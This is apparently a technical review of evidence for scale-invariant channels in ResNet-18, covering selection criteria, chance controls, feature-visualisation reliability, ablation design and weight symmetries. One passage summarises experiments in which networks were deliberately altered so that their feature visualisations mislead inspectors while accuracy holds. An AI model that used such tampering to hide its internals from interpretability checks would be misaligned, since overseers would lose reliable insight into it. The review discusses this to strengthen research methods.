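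Neither criterion compares Post's response to an image with its response to the same image at another size. The zoom criterion enlarges an image but measures Pre. The ratio criterion measures Post but uses two different images, both at their original size. A channel can therefore pass even if Post collapses when its feature grows:

| Image | In | Pre | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| X_In (a thin cylinder) | 6 | −2 | 4 |
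| X_Pre | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| S(X_In) (the same cylinder, twice as thick) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The zoom criterion compares ReLU(−2) = 0 with 0.3, so the channel passes. The ratio is 4/5 = 0.8, well within the limits. Yet doubling the cylinder's size cuts Post from 4 to 0.3, a thirteenfold drop.

The extra criterion of 2024 is tested by shrinking Pre's preferred image and measuring In, so it doesn't exclude this channel. If In rises from 0 to 0.3 and Pre falls to zero, the channel passes again, even though Post drops from 5 to 0.3. The channel would score only 0.3/5 + 0.3/6 = 0.11 on Longon's scale metric, compared with about 2 for a perfect match. But Longon uses the metric only to rank channels that have already passed, and sets no minimum score.

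*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical errors in the field, lists this kind of mismatch, in which researchers measure one quantity and make a claim about another, among four common failures. Fixing it here takes almost no extra computation. The network computes Post immediately after Pre when it processes the enlarged image, so the missing number comes from a run that the test already needs.

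For 75 of the 77 channels that passed in 2025, the existing measurements would give a partial answer. These channels are in the simple blocks, where In is never negative, so Post is always at least as large as Pre. If Pre is 3.0 for the enlarged image, Post must be at least 3.0, so a channel whose Post was 5.0 for the original image would keep at least 60 per cent of its response. The other two channels are in block 2.0, where In can be negative and cancel Pre.

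### Unrelated features and constant responses

The invented channel C described earlier responded to thin cylinders and to fur, and had a ratio near 1 although these features were unrelated. Real networks also contain units with two preferences. The 2019 survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* describes a unit in the classifier CaffeNet that responded to both human and lion faces. A network can easily produce a unit with two preferences by adding two separately computed values.

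Channel C failed only the zoom criterion, because enlarging the cylinder lowered Pre's response from 0.5 to −2.0. But the criterion requires only an increase of any size, so the channel would have passed if the response had risen to 0.6. That increase of 0.1 is about 2 per cent of Pre's response to its own preferred image, and the slight blur from the zoom could easily cause it.

A channel can also pass because its response barely changes from image to image. Suppose that batch normalisation adds a large constant, so Pre is about 4 for every image, including a plain grey one, except its own preferred image, where it reaches 5. In adds 1 for its own preferred image and 0 for Pre's, so Post is 5 for both and the ratio is exactly 1. If the zoom raises Pre from 4.0 to 4.1, the channel passes both criteria, even though its response to a grey square is 80 per cent of its response to either preferred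 image. The criteria include no unrelated image that would expose this, although a person looking at the preferred images might notice that they show nothing in particular.

### Sizes between and beyond the two images

Even if X_In and X_Pre do show the same feature at two sizes, equal responses to both don't establish how the channel responds to sizes in between. Suppose that the best sizes of In and Pre differ by a factor of two, and that each response falls off as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of size. If the two peaks are four standard deviations apart, Post is 1.00 at either peak but only 0.27 halfway between them, at 1.41 times the smaller size. The channel passes with a perfect ratio and a large increase in Pre, even though it responds to two separate sizes and misses most of the sizes between them.

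The new photographs among Post's top nine are some indirect evidence against such a dip, but nobody has measured the sizes of the features in them. The test also doesn't cover sizes smaller than In's preferred size or larger than Pre's.

### A twofold zoom for fields that differ by half

The zoom doubles sizes, but Pre's receptive field is only about 1.4 to 1.6 times as wide as In's in blocks 1.1 to 3.1. If the features differ in size by the same factor as the fields, the zoom is too large.

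This matters because 1.44, the factor in block 3.1, is close to √2 (about 1.41), the midpoint between 1 and 2 on a logarithmic scale. A pattern at its original size is therefore almost as close to Pre's best size as the doubled pattern is. If Pre's tuning is a symmetrical bell curve with a standard deviation of half a doubling, doubling the image raises Pre's response only from 0.58 to 0.63 of its peak, whereas enlarging the image by a factor of 1.44 would raise it to 1.00.

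A genuine pair of copies could therefore pass by a small margin, or fail if their sizes differ by a factor of less than 1.41. But a pair whose sizes differ by a factor of four could pass, because doubling brings the small one closer to the large one, even though the sum may respond weakly to sizes in between. Theoretical field widths are only a rough guide to feature sizes, so the real factor may differ from 1.44. A series of smaller enlargements would determine the real factor for each channel.

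### How many channels would pass by chance

Longon reports that 18 per cent of the channels in blocks 2.1 and 3.1 pass, but not how many would pass if the sizes of In and Pre were unrelated. Without that number, it's hard to know whether 18 per cent is a lot.

A rough calculation shows that the chance rate need not be small. Suppose that In and Pre are unrelated, and that enlarging In's image is as likely to raise Pre as to lower it. Let q be the probability that Pre is positive for the enlarged image, and also for the original, and let r be the probability that it is positive for both. The channel passes the zoom criterion whenever Pre changes from negative to positive, which has probability q − r, and in half of the cases in which both values are positive. The total is

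P = (q − r) + r/2 = q − r/2.

If Pre is positive half the time, P is 25 per cent when the two values always have the same sign and 37.5 per cent when they are independent. If half the channels in a block also met the ratio criterion, independently of the zoom, between 12.5 and 19 per cent would pass both by chance, a range that includes the observed 18 per cent.

These inputs are assumptions, and real chance rates could be much lower. The same assumptions would predict dozens of channels that meet both resizing criteria in each of blocks 4.0 and 4.1, but Longon found only a few. (Those blocks may not be typical, because the zoom damages large patterns.) The calculation shows only that the percentage alone can't rule out that the selected channels met the criteria by chance. The contrast between block types can't rule this out either, because the mix ratios alone could produce that contrast.

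A direct control would pair In from one channel with Pre from another in the same block. For example, the two criteria could be applied to an artificial Post defined as ReLU(In₁₇₈ + Pre₄₀), which combines In from channel 178 with Pre from channel 40. In block 3.1, this requires no further synthesis, only the 256 preferred images of In, their 256 enlarged versions and the 256 preferred images of Pre. Running the network once on each image gives every channel's In and Pre at the centre unit, so 768 runs are enough to test all 256 × 255 = 65,280 mismatched pairs.

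The share of mismatched pairs that pass estimates the chance rate. Block 3.1 had 46 passing channels. At a chance rate of 10 per cent, we would expect about 26, with a standard deviation of about 5, so 46 would be strong evidence of something beyond chance. At 15 per cent, we would expect 38, and 46 would be unremarkable. Some mismatched pairs would still show the same pattern at two sizes, such as In from channel 113 and Pre from channel 178, since both channels respond to slanted cylinders. These pairs would raise the estimate slightly and make the control stricter.

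Training may also have matched the strengths of In and Pre within each channel. If so, mismatched pairs would fail the ratio criterion more often for reasons unrelated to size. A fair comparison would therefore include only pairs that meet the ratio criterion and measure how many of them also meet the zoom criterion.

Interpretability researchers have good reason to run such controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found "active" regions because it didn't correct for the many comparisons it made. The paper reproduces the effect in BERT, a language model. Even with random weights, some components of BERT's activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive or negative. The paper recommends testing each finding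 against versions of the system that lack the proposed mechanism. It notes that 20 such versions can be enough, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, just below 0.05. This advice applies to Longon's work, which tested 1,856 channels. To Longon's credit, the 2025 paper displays every channel that passed, not just the most convincing ones.

### Variation between runs

Running the synthesis again produces different images and may select different channels, which would explain why three of block 2.0's channels passed in 2024 but not in 2025. Longon doesn't report repeated runs under the same settings, so how much the selection varies between runs is unknown.

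Evidence from elsewhere suggests that the kind of feature is fairly stable. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* reports that different random starts often lead to similar images. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied the method to a model that predicts activity in the human brain, with five random starts for each of seven brain regions. All five images for a region had the same general character, such as streaks or parts of faces, but differed in their exact geometry. (One of the 35 published images is a replacement, chosen because it was the clearest face the method had produced.)

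We can describe a channel in words if its images show the same kind of feature in every run, but Longon's criteria depend on exact numbers. Suppose a channel's ratio averages 1.4 over many runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. It will exceed the upper limit of 1.5 in about one run in six, although its images may look the same every time. The zoom criterion is even less reliable for channels near its threshold. If enlarging the image has no real effect on Pre, the result will depend on small random differences, and the channel may pass in up to half of all runs.

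Repeated runs would solve much of this. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel develop an automatic score for how well example images explain a unit, and advise averaging over several sets of images when the method that produces them is random. Repeating Longon's test in the same way would show how often a channel passes, for example in nine runs out of ten, rather than only whether it passed once.

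### Do preferred images predict responses to photographs?

Longon's study uses preferred images both as inputs for measuring the network's responses and as pictures from which people name the feature. The measurements are accurate whatever an image looks like, but they may be a poor guide to the network's behaviour on photographs. The accuracy of the names depends on how well people can understand a unit from such pictures.

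Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) address the first of these concerns in *Don't trust your eyes*, beginning with networks that they altered on purpose. In one experiment, they added to InceptionV1 a small classifier that distinguished synthetic images from photographs with more than 99 per cent accuracy, and used its output to switch units between two behaviours. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its preferred image showed something unrelated. The share of photographs that InceptionV1 classified correctly fell only slightly, from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

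In another experiment, on ResNet-50, they gave all 512 channels of a layer nearly identical preferred images without changing the network's accuracy. This worked because synthetic images usually produce much stronger activations than photographs, so the added components could stay inactive until an activation exceeded any produced by photographs.

Nobody has tampered with ResNet-18 in this way, so these experiments show only that preferred images can be misleading. But the gap in activation strength also matters for unaltered networks. For example, Post might respond at 30 to both preferred images, a ratio of 1, but reach 10 for photographs of thin cylinders and only 3 for photographs of thick ones. The channel would then be scale-invariant only at activation levels that never occur in normal use. In Bladon and Bent's brain model, the predicted response to the best synthetic face was about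 four times the predicted response to a photograph of a face.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. For each category, they compared the activations from the category's preferred image with those from photographs, layer by layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs from the same category, and 0 is the similarity between photographs from different categories. Preferred images scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. The network therefore produced the high final activations largely by processing preferred images differently from photographs.

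The units in that test were the network's final outputs. Longon's centre units are in the middle of a different network, with fewer layers in which the routes could diverge, so the result doesn't directly apply to them. The same comparison would be easy to make for In and Pre, using their top photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that, for general neural networks, knowing a function's highest and lowest values and the images that produce them can't guarantee a better prediction for other images than always guessing the midpoint. This is because another network of the same kind can share those extremes and behave differently everywhere else. Functions known to change slowly as the image changes are an exception. Longon's test uses more information than the extremes, since it also measures Pre on an enlarged image, but the theorem illustrates why a few measurements can't determine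 Post's response at every size. Measuring the response at many closely spaced sizes would show whether it does change slowly. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using preferred images to explore a network, but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis.

Preferred images can also contain patterns unrelated to their target. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) synthesised an image for each of ResNet-50's categories with the standard method that Longon also uses, and the network assigned only 21.3 per cent of them to the intended category. *VITAL*'s own method, which matches the statistics of internal activations to those of real photographs, reached 99.9 per cent. If an image optimised for In contains similar stray patterns, some of them may affect Pre, and enlarging them could change Pre for reasons unrelated to In's feature.

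### How much a person can tell from the pictures

Studies with human participants bear on labels such as "cylinder" and "spotted texture". In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people example images for a channel of InceptionV1 and asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. People were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic examples and 92 per cent with photographs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With only one example instead of several, the figures fell to 65 and 73 per cent. The synthetic images were informative, but less so than photographs, and a single one is weak evidence about a channel.

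That task used photographs with extreme activations. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested people on a slightly harder version for ResNet-50, using photographs with less extreme activations. People shown synthetic examples did little better than chance. This is a problem for a claim about scale invariance, because such a claim concerns how a response changes over a range of sizes, not only where it peaks.

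Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues came closer to Longon's question in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), which tested whether people could predict the effect of changing an image. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a plain square covering a different place, and chose the copy that would activate the unit more. They were right about 67 per cent of the time with synthetic examples, 60 per cent with no examples, and 66 to 67 per cent with other kinds of examples, including ordinary photographs. Covering part of an image differs from resizing it, but both require the observer to work out which aspect of the image the unit depends on.

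Expectations may also influence what people see in Longon's grids. Görgün and colleagues warn that telling participants what an image is meant to show introduces a bias, and a reader of Longon's paper already knows to look for a small and a large version of one feature. A blind test would avoid this. It could show people In's image from one channel beside Pre's images from five channels and ask them to find the match. If they succeeded much more than one time in five, the caption alone could not explain the resemblance.

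### What the repeat with photographs adds

Longon's best answer to doubts about synthetic images is the 2024 repeat with photographs, which 23 channels passed. In those channels, Post responds about equally to the photographs that most activate In and to those that most activate Pre. This rules out the example in which the two responses match only at unnaturally high activations. A flaw in the synthesis is also less likely to explain the results, because photographs lack the artefacts of synthetic images.

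But the repeat with photographs uses the same inequalities, so it has the same gaps. It never measures Post on a resized photograph, sets no minimum for the increase and includes no chance rate. Pre is also averaged over nine photographs, so a single photograph could be enough for the channel to meet the zoom criterion. For example, if Pre is 9 for one enlarged photograph and zero for the other eight, the average is 1.

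The choice of photographs matters too. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect of keeping only images above an activation threshold. Many of these images tend to lie just above it, so moving the threshold slightly can replace some of them and change the apparent meaning of a feature. In a simulated example, a small shift changed such a selection up to about twice as much as it changed one that gave every image a weight increasing smoothly with activation. Taking the top nine photographs is a similar cut-off. It also leaves out photographs with moderate responses, which are the most likely to show the size at which the response begins to fall.

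### Whether the criteria are even necessary

Scale-invariant channels can fail the criteria in theory, and some probably do in practice, although Longon suggests that the criteria may be necessary. Suppose that Pre has the same positive response to a cylinder of any thickness. Enlarging X_In then leaves Pre unchanged, so the channel fails the zoom criterion, which requires an increase. If In's response is also constant across thicknesses, the channel fails even though Post is perfectly scale invariant.

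A real channel's response would not be perfectly constant, so small side effects of the zoom would determine the test's outcome. Such channels are plausible because the convolutions inside a block could combine several sizes before the residual sum. The test also misses pairs with the large copy at In.

The ratio criterion can also reject invariant channels. For example, Post might respond at 5 to a cylinder of any thickness, while Pre is also sensitive to colour. Optimising for Pre would then produce a red cylinder, to which Post might respond at 9. The ratio would be 5/9 ≈ 0.56, below the limit of 2/3, even though the difference comes from colour, not size.

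The criteria are therefore best understood as a search for one proposed mechanism, in which a residual sum combines a small copy with a sufficiently larger one. Channels that fail may still be scale invariant, and those that pass need further tests. Comparing a channel's responses to the same image at different sizes would be a more direct way to find scale-invariant channels, whether or not they pass. Another option is to look for variety in the images that activate Post. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, synthesised batches of images that all strongly activated one unit but differed from each other as much as possible. In the classifier VGG-19, some units were almost perfectly invariant to phase, the exact position of the light and dark bands in a striped pattern. If Post is scale invariant,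 such a batch should include the same feature at several sizes. This method requires no assumption about what In and Pre each contribute.

### A stronger test

The following procedure combines these remedies. Its thresholds are suggestions, and researchers should fix them before they look at the results.

1. **Collect several images per channel.** Synthesise ten preferred images each for In and Pre from different random starts, and a varied batch for Post. Add the photographs that most activate each of the three.
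2. **Resize only the feature.** Cut out the central pattern with a soft edge and place it on plain grey, so that no background enters or leaves the frame. Show it at nine sizes from half to double, each about 1.19 times the last, and blur it before shrinking. Use a narrower range for patterns that would not fit in the frame at double size.
3. **Measure Post at every size.** Find the range over which it stays above two thirds of its highest value, and require the largest size in that range to be at least twice the smallest. The channel whose response fell from 4 to 0.3 would fail here.
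4. **Check that the channel is selective.** Show it the preferred images of other channels at the same sizes. Post should usually stay below a third of its highest value, which excludes channels that respond to everything.
5. **Check what the sum contributes.** Measure the same range for In and Pre. The residual sum has increased the channel's tolerance only if Post's range is wider than either of theirs. For Longon's mechanism in particular, In should also peak at a smaller size than Pre.
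6. **Estimate the chance rate.** Apply steps 3 to 5 to artificial channels that combine In from one channel with Pre from another, and compare the share that pass with the share of real channels.
7. **Repeat and report.** Give the number of random starts on which each channel passes, and select only those that pass on at least eight out of ten. Then test the selected channels on photographs that played no part in the selection.

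## What happens when the selected channels are removed

A channel could respond the same way to an object at every size without helping the network recognise resized objects. Later layers might give its output little weight or use it for something unrelated to size. Researchers test whether a network relies on a channel by disabling it and measuring how the classifications change, which is called ablation.

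Earlier ablation studies found that a channel's visible properties are a poor guide to its importance. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, disabled channels one at a time to test whether those that responded mainly to one category mattered most. In a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, they mattered no more than the others. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, they tended to matter less (a rank correlation of −0.43). *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that, in the deeper half of a vision transformer, removing the activity patterns associated with certain categories harmed performance on other categories more than on those categories.

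Neither study examined tolerance to size, so the importance of Longon's channels has to be measured directly. Longon's 2025 paper does this for the two blocks with the most selected channels.

### Longon's experiment

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take all the selected channels of one block: 23 of the 128 channels in block 2.1, or 46 of the 256 in block 3.1.
2. Mean-ablate them. At every position, replace the channel's activation with one fixed number, its average activation at the centre unit. The channel then carries no information about the photograph.
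3. Crop ImageNet's validation photographs by 10 to 50 per cent and stretch each crop back to full size, which enlarges whatever is left in it.
4. Measure the accuracy. Then restore the selected channels, ablate equally many randomly chosen channels that were not selected, and measure again. Repeat this for ten random draws.

Cropping away a fraction c of the width and height enlarges the contents by a factor of 1/(1 − c):

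| Cropped from width and height | Zoom factor | Share of the picture's area that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 81% |
| 20% | 1.25 | 64% |
| 30% | 1.43 | 49% |
| 40% | 1.67 | 36% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 25% |

For each zoom factor z, the result is a ratio of two accuracies, averaged over the ten draws:

R(z) = accuracy without the selected channels / accuracy without the random channels.

A low ratio means that the selected channels matter more than the random ones, but this could be because they are more useful for objects of all sizes. Longon therefore accepted only random sets that did at least as much damage as the selected channels on unscaled photographs. For block 3.1, Longon also accepted sets that came within 1 per cent, presumably because too few random sets of 46 did enough damage. The unscaled ratio is therefore at least 1 in block 2.1 and at least about 0.99 in block 3.1.

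Because of this rule, a ratio means little by itself, and the informative comparison is between each scaled ratio and the unscaled one. With invented numbers:

| Photographs | Accuracy without the selected channels | Accuracy without the random channels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | 64.0% | 63.0% | 1.016 |
| Enlarged twofold | 45.0% | 45.5% | 0.989 |

Accuracy drops in both columns because enlarged photographs are harder to classify whichever channels are removed. It drops by 19 points without the selected channels and by 17.5 without the random ones, so the ratio falls. If the selected channels had no special role in handling size, the ratio should stay near 1.016.

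Longon reports that the selected channels mattered relatively more on enlarged photographs, and calls the effects small but consistent. Longon presents the link to the network's behaviour as tentative.

The selected channels could play a real role even if removing them has only a small effect. Morcos and colleagues found that networks with batch normalisation, which ResNet-18 uses, withstand the removal of channels better than networks without it. The random sets may also contain size-tolerant channels that the selection criteria missed, which would reduce the difference between removing the selected channels and removing random ones.

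Removing the selected channels together was sensible because one channel can compensate for the loss of another. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts that removing single units suggested that selectivity for a category was useless or even harmful, while removing several at once suggested that it was mildly beneficial. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found the same kind of redundancy among whole blocks of an image classifier. Removing all the blocks of one type reduced accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the reductions from removing each block alone. However, a group result doesn't show how much each channel contributes, so channel 178 may contribute a lot to the effect in block 3.1 or nothing.

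### How much ten random sets can show

Ten draws are few for detecting a small effect. Even if the selected channels beat all ten, the p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. The same calculation gives 1/21 for 20 comparisons.

Other researchers have used far more draws. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) reports that removing 140 chosen channels from an image-denoising network reduced a measure of sensitivity to illusions by 43.8 per cent. Removing a random set of 140 channels reduced it by only 4.7 per cent on average across 500 draws, though the effect varied widely (standard deviation 12.6). The p-value was 0.008, which is lower than ten draws could give.

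The agreement across zoom factors and across two blocks adds only limited support, because the five ratios in each block come from crops of the same photographs and use the same selected channels. If those channels matter for enlarged photographs for some unrelated reason, all five ratios will fall. The spread across draws measures only the effect of choosing different random channels, not how the result would change with another trained copy of ResNet-18 or another run of the image synthesis, which would select somewhat different channels.

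The rule for accepting random sets may also bias the result towards Longon's hypothesis. It selects sets whose removal causes unusually high damage on unscaled photographs, and part of that damage will be specific to those photographs. On enlarged photographs, the damage from removing the same sets will tend to be closer to average, a case of regression to the mean.

Suppose that removing a random set of channels lowers accuracy by 3 points on average at either size, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the drops at the two sizes have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose also that removing the selected channels lowers accuracy by 4 points at both sizes, so they have no special role in handling size. The random sets that meet the acceptance rule, a drop of at least 4 points on unscaled photographs, lower accuracy by 4.5 points on average there but only 4.2 on enlarged ones. If the intact network's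 accuracy is 70 per cent at both sizes, the ratio of accuracy without the selected channels to accuracy without the accepted random sets falls from 66/65.5 = 1.008 on unscaled photographs to 66/65.8 = 1.003 on enlarged ones. The acceptance rule alone produces this fall of half a per cent.

Keeping every random set could avoid this bias. For each set, the performance lost by removing it would be plotted for enlarged photographs against the loss for unscaled ones. The trend line shows how much loss to expect at the larger size for a given loss at the original size. If the selected channels lie well above the line, they matter more for enlarged photographs than expected from their general usefulness. Kousar and Zia needed about two minutes to run one of their networks on all 50,000 validation photographs. At that speed, testing 200 random sets at six sizes would take 40 hours.

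Work on language models shows why removal experiments need to control for general usefulness. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) removed attention heads, the parts that move information between words, from the language model GPT-2 small. Huang chose five heads using half of the examples of a word-copying task and tested them on the other half. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random heads, and none of 1,000 random draws lowered it as much. But when Huang subtracted the effect on an unrelated arithmetic task, the five heads no longer differed clearly from random ones (p = 0.078), and a larger rerun weakened the result further (p = 0.27). The heads were certainly important, but there was no firm evidence that they were important for copying in particular. Longon's comparison of scaled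 and unscaled ratios has the same purpose as Huang's subtraction, which is to test whether the removed parts matter for a specific function, and this is harder to establish than general importance.

Matching on damage also doesn't control for other differences between the channels. The selected channels might be active more often, or more strongly, than the random ones. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), a study of audio-language models, compares some of its chosen neurons with 20 random sets that have similar average activity and are active about as often. The ResNet-18 experiment could do the same with activations it already computes.

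### The replacement value

Mean ablation is meant to delete the information in a component's output, but it does so by replacing the output with its average, which can cause harm of its own. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates the two effects. Deletion is the harm from losing what the component computed, and only this harm is evidence that the network needed the component. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value, which can make later layers process the input as if it were something else.

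To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least harm, starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent. For the median component in a test on GPT-2 small, this constant did 33 per cent as much damage as the mean and 11 per cent as much as zero. So in a typical case, about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation came from the replacement value.

Replacing a channel's activations with zero was worse than replacing them with their mean there, but Morcos and colleagues found the reverse in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, possibly because a channel after a ReLU is often zero when its feature is absent. For a channel that detects cylinders, a positive average at every position would correspond to a faint cylinder everywhere in the picture, which no photograph contains.

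Longon's use of the centre unit may make this worse. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a channel that detects parts of objects may have a higher mean activation there than near the edges. Copying the central mean to all 196 positions of block 3.1's map would then put an object-like signal in the background. Morcos and colleagues instead calculated a separate mean for each position.

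The best replacement may also depend on the zoom. Kousar and Zia ran one network on images 384 pixels across instead of 224, and compared mean ablation with random disturbances of the same size. With means recalculated for the larger images, mean ablation did 0.23 percentage points more damage than the random disturbances. With means from the smaller images, the difference was close to zero (−0.005 points). In Longon's experiment, enlarging a photograph changes how often a channel detects its feature, so each zoom factor should have its own means.

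Even a well-chosen average can produce an unnatural combination of activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with two activations whose natural values all lie within a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle, but combining the first number of one with the second number of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside it, 1.41 from the centre. When 46 channels of block 3.1 are set to their averages, the other 210 keep their values for the photograph, and the two sets of values may not occur together naturally. This is harmless if the mismatch doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate pathways that the network never uses on real images.

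The random sets have the same problems, so some of the error cancels in the ratio. It won't cancel fully if ablation changes the selected channels' activations more than the random channels'. Kousar and Zia control for the size of the change by taking the change that ablation makes to a block's output, shuffling it among the channels and applying that instead. In the block whose removal lowered accuracy most, ablation lowered it by 1.13 points and the shuffled change by 1.29, so the block's apparent importance came from its position in the network and not from what it computed. In DeiT-Small, a purely attention-based classifier, the effects of ablation and shuffling differed by as much as 8.7 points in a single layer, which shows that the control can detect real differences. A similar control for ResNet-18 could apply the selected channels' changes to randomly chosen channels of the same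 block.

### What else changes when a photograph is enlarged

Longon only enlarges the photographs, so the experiment doesn't test whether the channels also help with shrunken objects, as scale-invariant channels should. ResNet-18's training included enlarged crops, so the network may tolerate enlargement and shrinking to different degrees.

Testing only enlarged photographs leaves open a simpler explanation than scale invariance. A channel that responded to thick cylinders but not thin ones would also matter more on enlarged photographs, because enlargement makes thin cylinders thick. Longon's hypothesis requires Pre to detect a large version of the feature, so the selected channels may help with large objects through Pre alone, regardless of what In contributes. Testing shrunken photographs would distinguish the two explanations, because a detector of thick cylinders should become less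 important on them, while a scale-invariant channel should not.

Cropping also removes context and parts of objects, so the classifier has to rely more on textures and fragments. Many of the selected channels respond to simple patterns such as spots and curves, which may be what remains useful in a fragment. These channels could therefore matter more after cropping even if size made no difference.

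A fairer comparison would use the same central 112 by 112 pixels twice, once enlarged to fill the frame and once at the original size on a plain grey background. Both images would then contain the same part of the object at different sizes. The grey border has effects of its own, but these would also be present in the results for the random sets.

Removing the selected channels may affect a few categories more than it affects overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that individual units matter mainly for particular categories and have little effect on overall accuracy. If removing the selected channels lowered accuracy by 20 points in just ten of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.2 points. Measuring accuracy by category could show whether the spotted-texture channel, for example, helps the network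 recognise enlarged leopards.

Accuracy changes only when the network's top answer does. Huang recommends measuring the log-probability of the correct category, which can show a loss of confidence even when the answer stays the same. However, some of Kousar and Zia's ablations lowered accuracy while raising the average log-probability of the correct category. Kousar and Zia recommend also recording the correct category's rank among all 1,000, because it doesn't change when the network merely becomes more or less confident.

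### Removing one contribution at a time

Ablation removes everything a channel does, which is the main reason the experiment doesn't establish the claim. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single units often respond to several kinds of feature. If channel 178 carries information about colour as well as cylinders, ablation deletes both. Even when a channel has only one feature, ablation removes its In, its Pre and their sum together, so the damage doesn't show whether the channel was useful because it added two sizes together.

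Researchers could instead remove a single contribution to the sum. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) defines this operation for any network: a component receives zero, or an average, from one of its sources and the true value from the rest. In a residual block, it gives two interventions for channel c:

- Remove In: Post_c = ReLU(average In_c + Pre_c).
- Remove Pre: Post_c = ReLU(In_c + average Pre_c).

The replacement must happen at the sum, because In is also part of the input to the block's convolutions, and changing it at the start of the block would alter Pre in all 256 channels. In Huang's study, a common way of "removing" an attention head had a similar flaw, because it acts after the network has mixed the heads together. None of the five heads it identified as important were among the five found by the correct method.

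The invented channel A from the earlier table shows what Longon's hypothesis predicts. Its In is 6.0 for a thin cylinder and 0.5 for a thick one, and its Pre is −1.0 and 5.5. Suppose that the averages over many photographs are 1.0 for In and −0.5 for Pre:

| Intervention | Post for a thin cylinder | Post for a thick cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Remove In | 0 | 6.5 |
| Remove Pre | 5.5 | 0 |

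Without In, the channel misses the thin cylinder, and without Pre it misses the thick one. If the network uses the channel to recognise objects at both sizes, removing In from the selected channels should mainly reduce accuracy on small objects, and removing Pre should mainly reduce it on large ones. One could test this by pasting cut-out objects onto a plain background at two sizes and measuring accuracy at each size after each removal.

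Random channels would still be needed as a control, because In has a narrower receptive field than Pre in every channel. Removing In from any channel may therefore harm performance on small objects more than on large ones. The prediction is that this difference is greater for the selected channels than for others.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation can show whether a property affects a trained network's performance, but not whether the network needed to learn that property. To test this for selectivity, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on units that responded mainly to one category. The networks did not need such selectivity, and in some cases learning it made them worse.

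A similar experiment for size would train several matched networks with skip connections and several without, then compare how fast their accuracy falls as objects grow or shrink. This is practical, since He and colleagues have already trained 18-layer networks without skip connections. But skip connections also make training easier, which might explain any difference. A closer match to Leavitt and Morcos's method would keep the skip connections and add a penalty whenever a channel's Post responds equally to a photograph and its enlarged copy. If the penalised networks recognised resized objects just as well, tolerance in single channels would be one solution that training happens to find, but the task would not require it.

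## Evidence in the weights: copies of one feature at several sizes

The weights show how the network computes a channel, whereas removing the channel can only show whether the network relies on it. If the network builds a small-circle detector and a large-circle detector from curves in the same way, the two detectors' connections should match after rescaling. Weights are also identical on every run, which gives them a practical advantage over preferred images.

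### A symmetry between weights

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, write the condition as

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)).

W(a → b) is the weight from unit a to unit b in a later layer. T is a transformation, such as a rotation or an enlargement, and T(a) is the unit that detects the transformed version of a's feature.

Suppose a detects a small arc shaped like an opening bracket, and b detects a small circle. The arc fits the left side of a circle, so the weight from a to b might be 0.8 there and −0.3 on the right, where the arc would curve the wrong way. If T doubles the size, T(a) detects an arc twice as large and T(b) detects a circle twice as large. The equation predicts that the weights from T(a) to T(b) are also 0.8 on the left and −0.3 on the right.

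The distances have to double too. If the arc sits 8 pixels from the centre of the small circle, it sits 16 pixels from the centre of the large one. If the large circle's inputs are also spaced twice as far apart, the arc is still one grid step from the centre, and the two filters can be identical. If the spacing is the same, the weights have to move one step further out.

Convolution guarantees this symmetry for shifts because it applies the same filter at every position. Some architectures also enforce it for rotation or scale. InceptionV1 and ResNet-18 do not, so any such match in these networks comes from training.

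The equation also predicts how a network would build an invariant unit. If b responds equally to a feature at every size, enlarging the feature turns b into itself, so T(b) = b and

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → b).

An invariant unit should therefore give the same weight to every copy of the feature.

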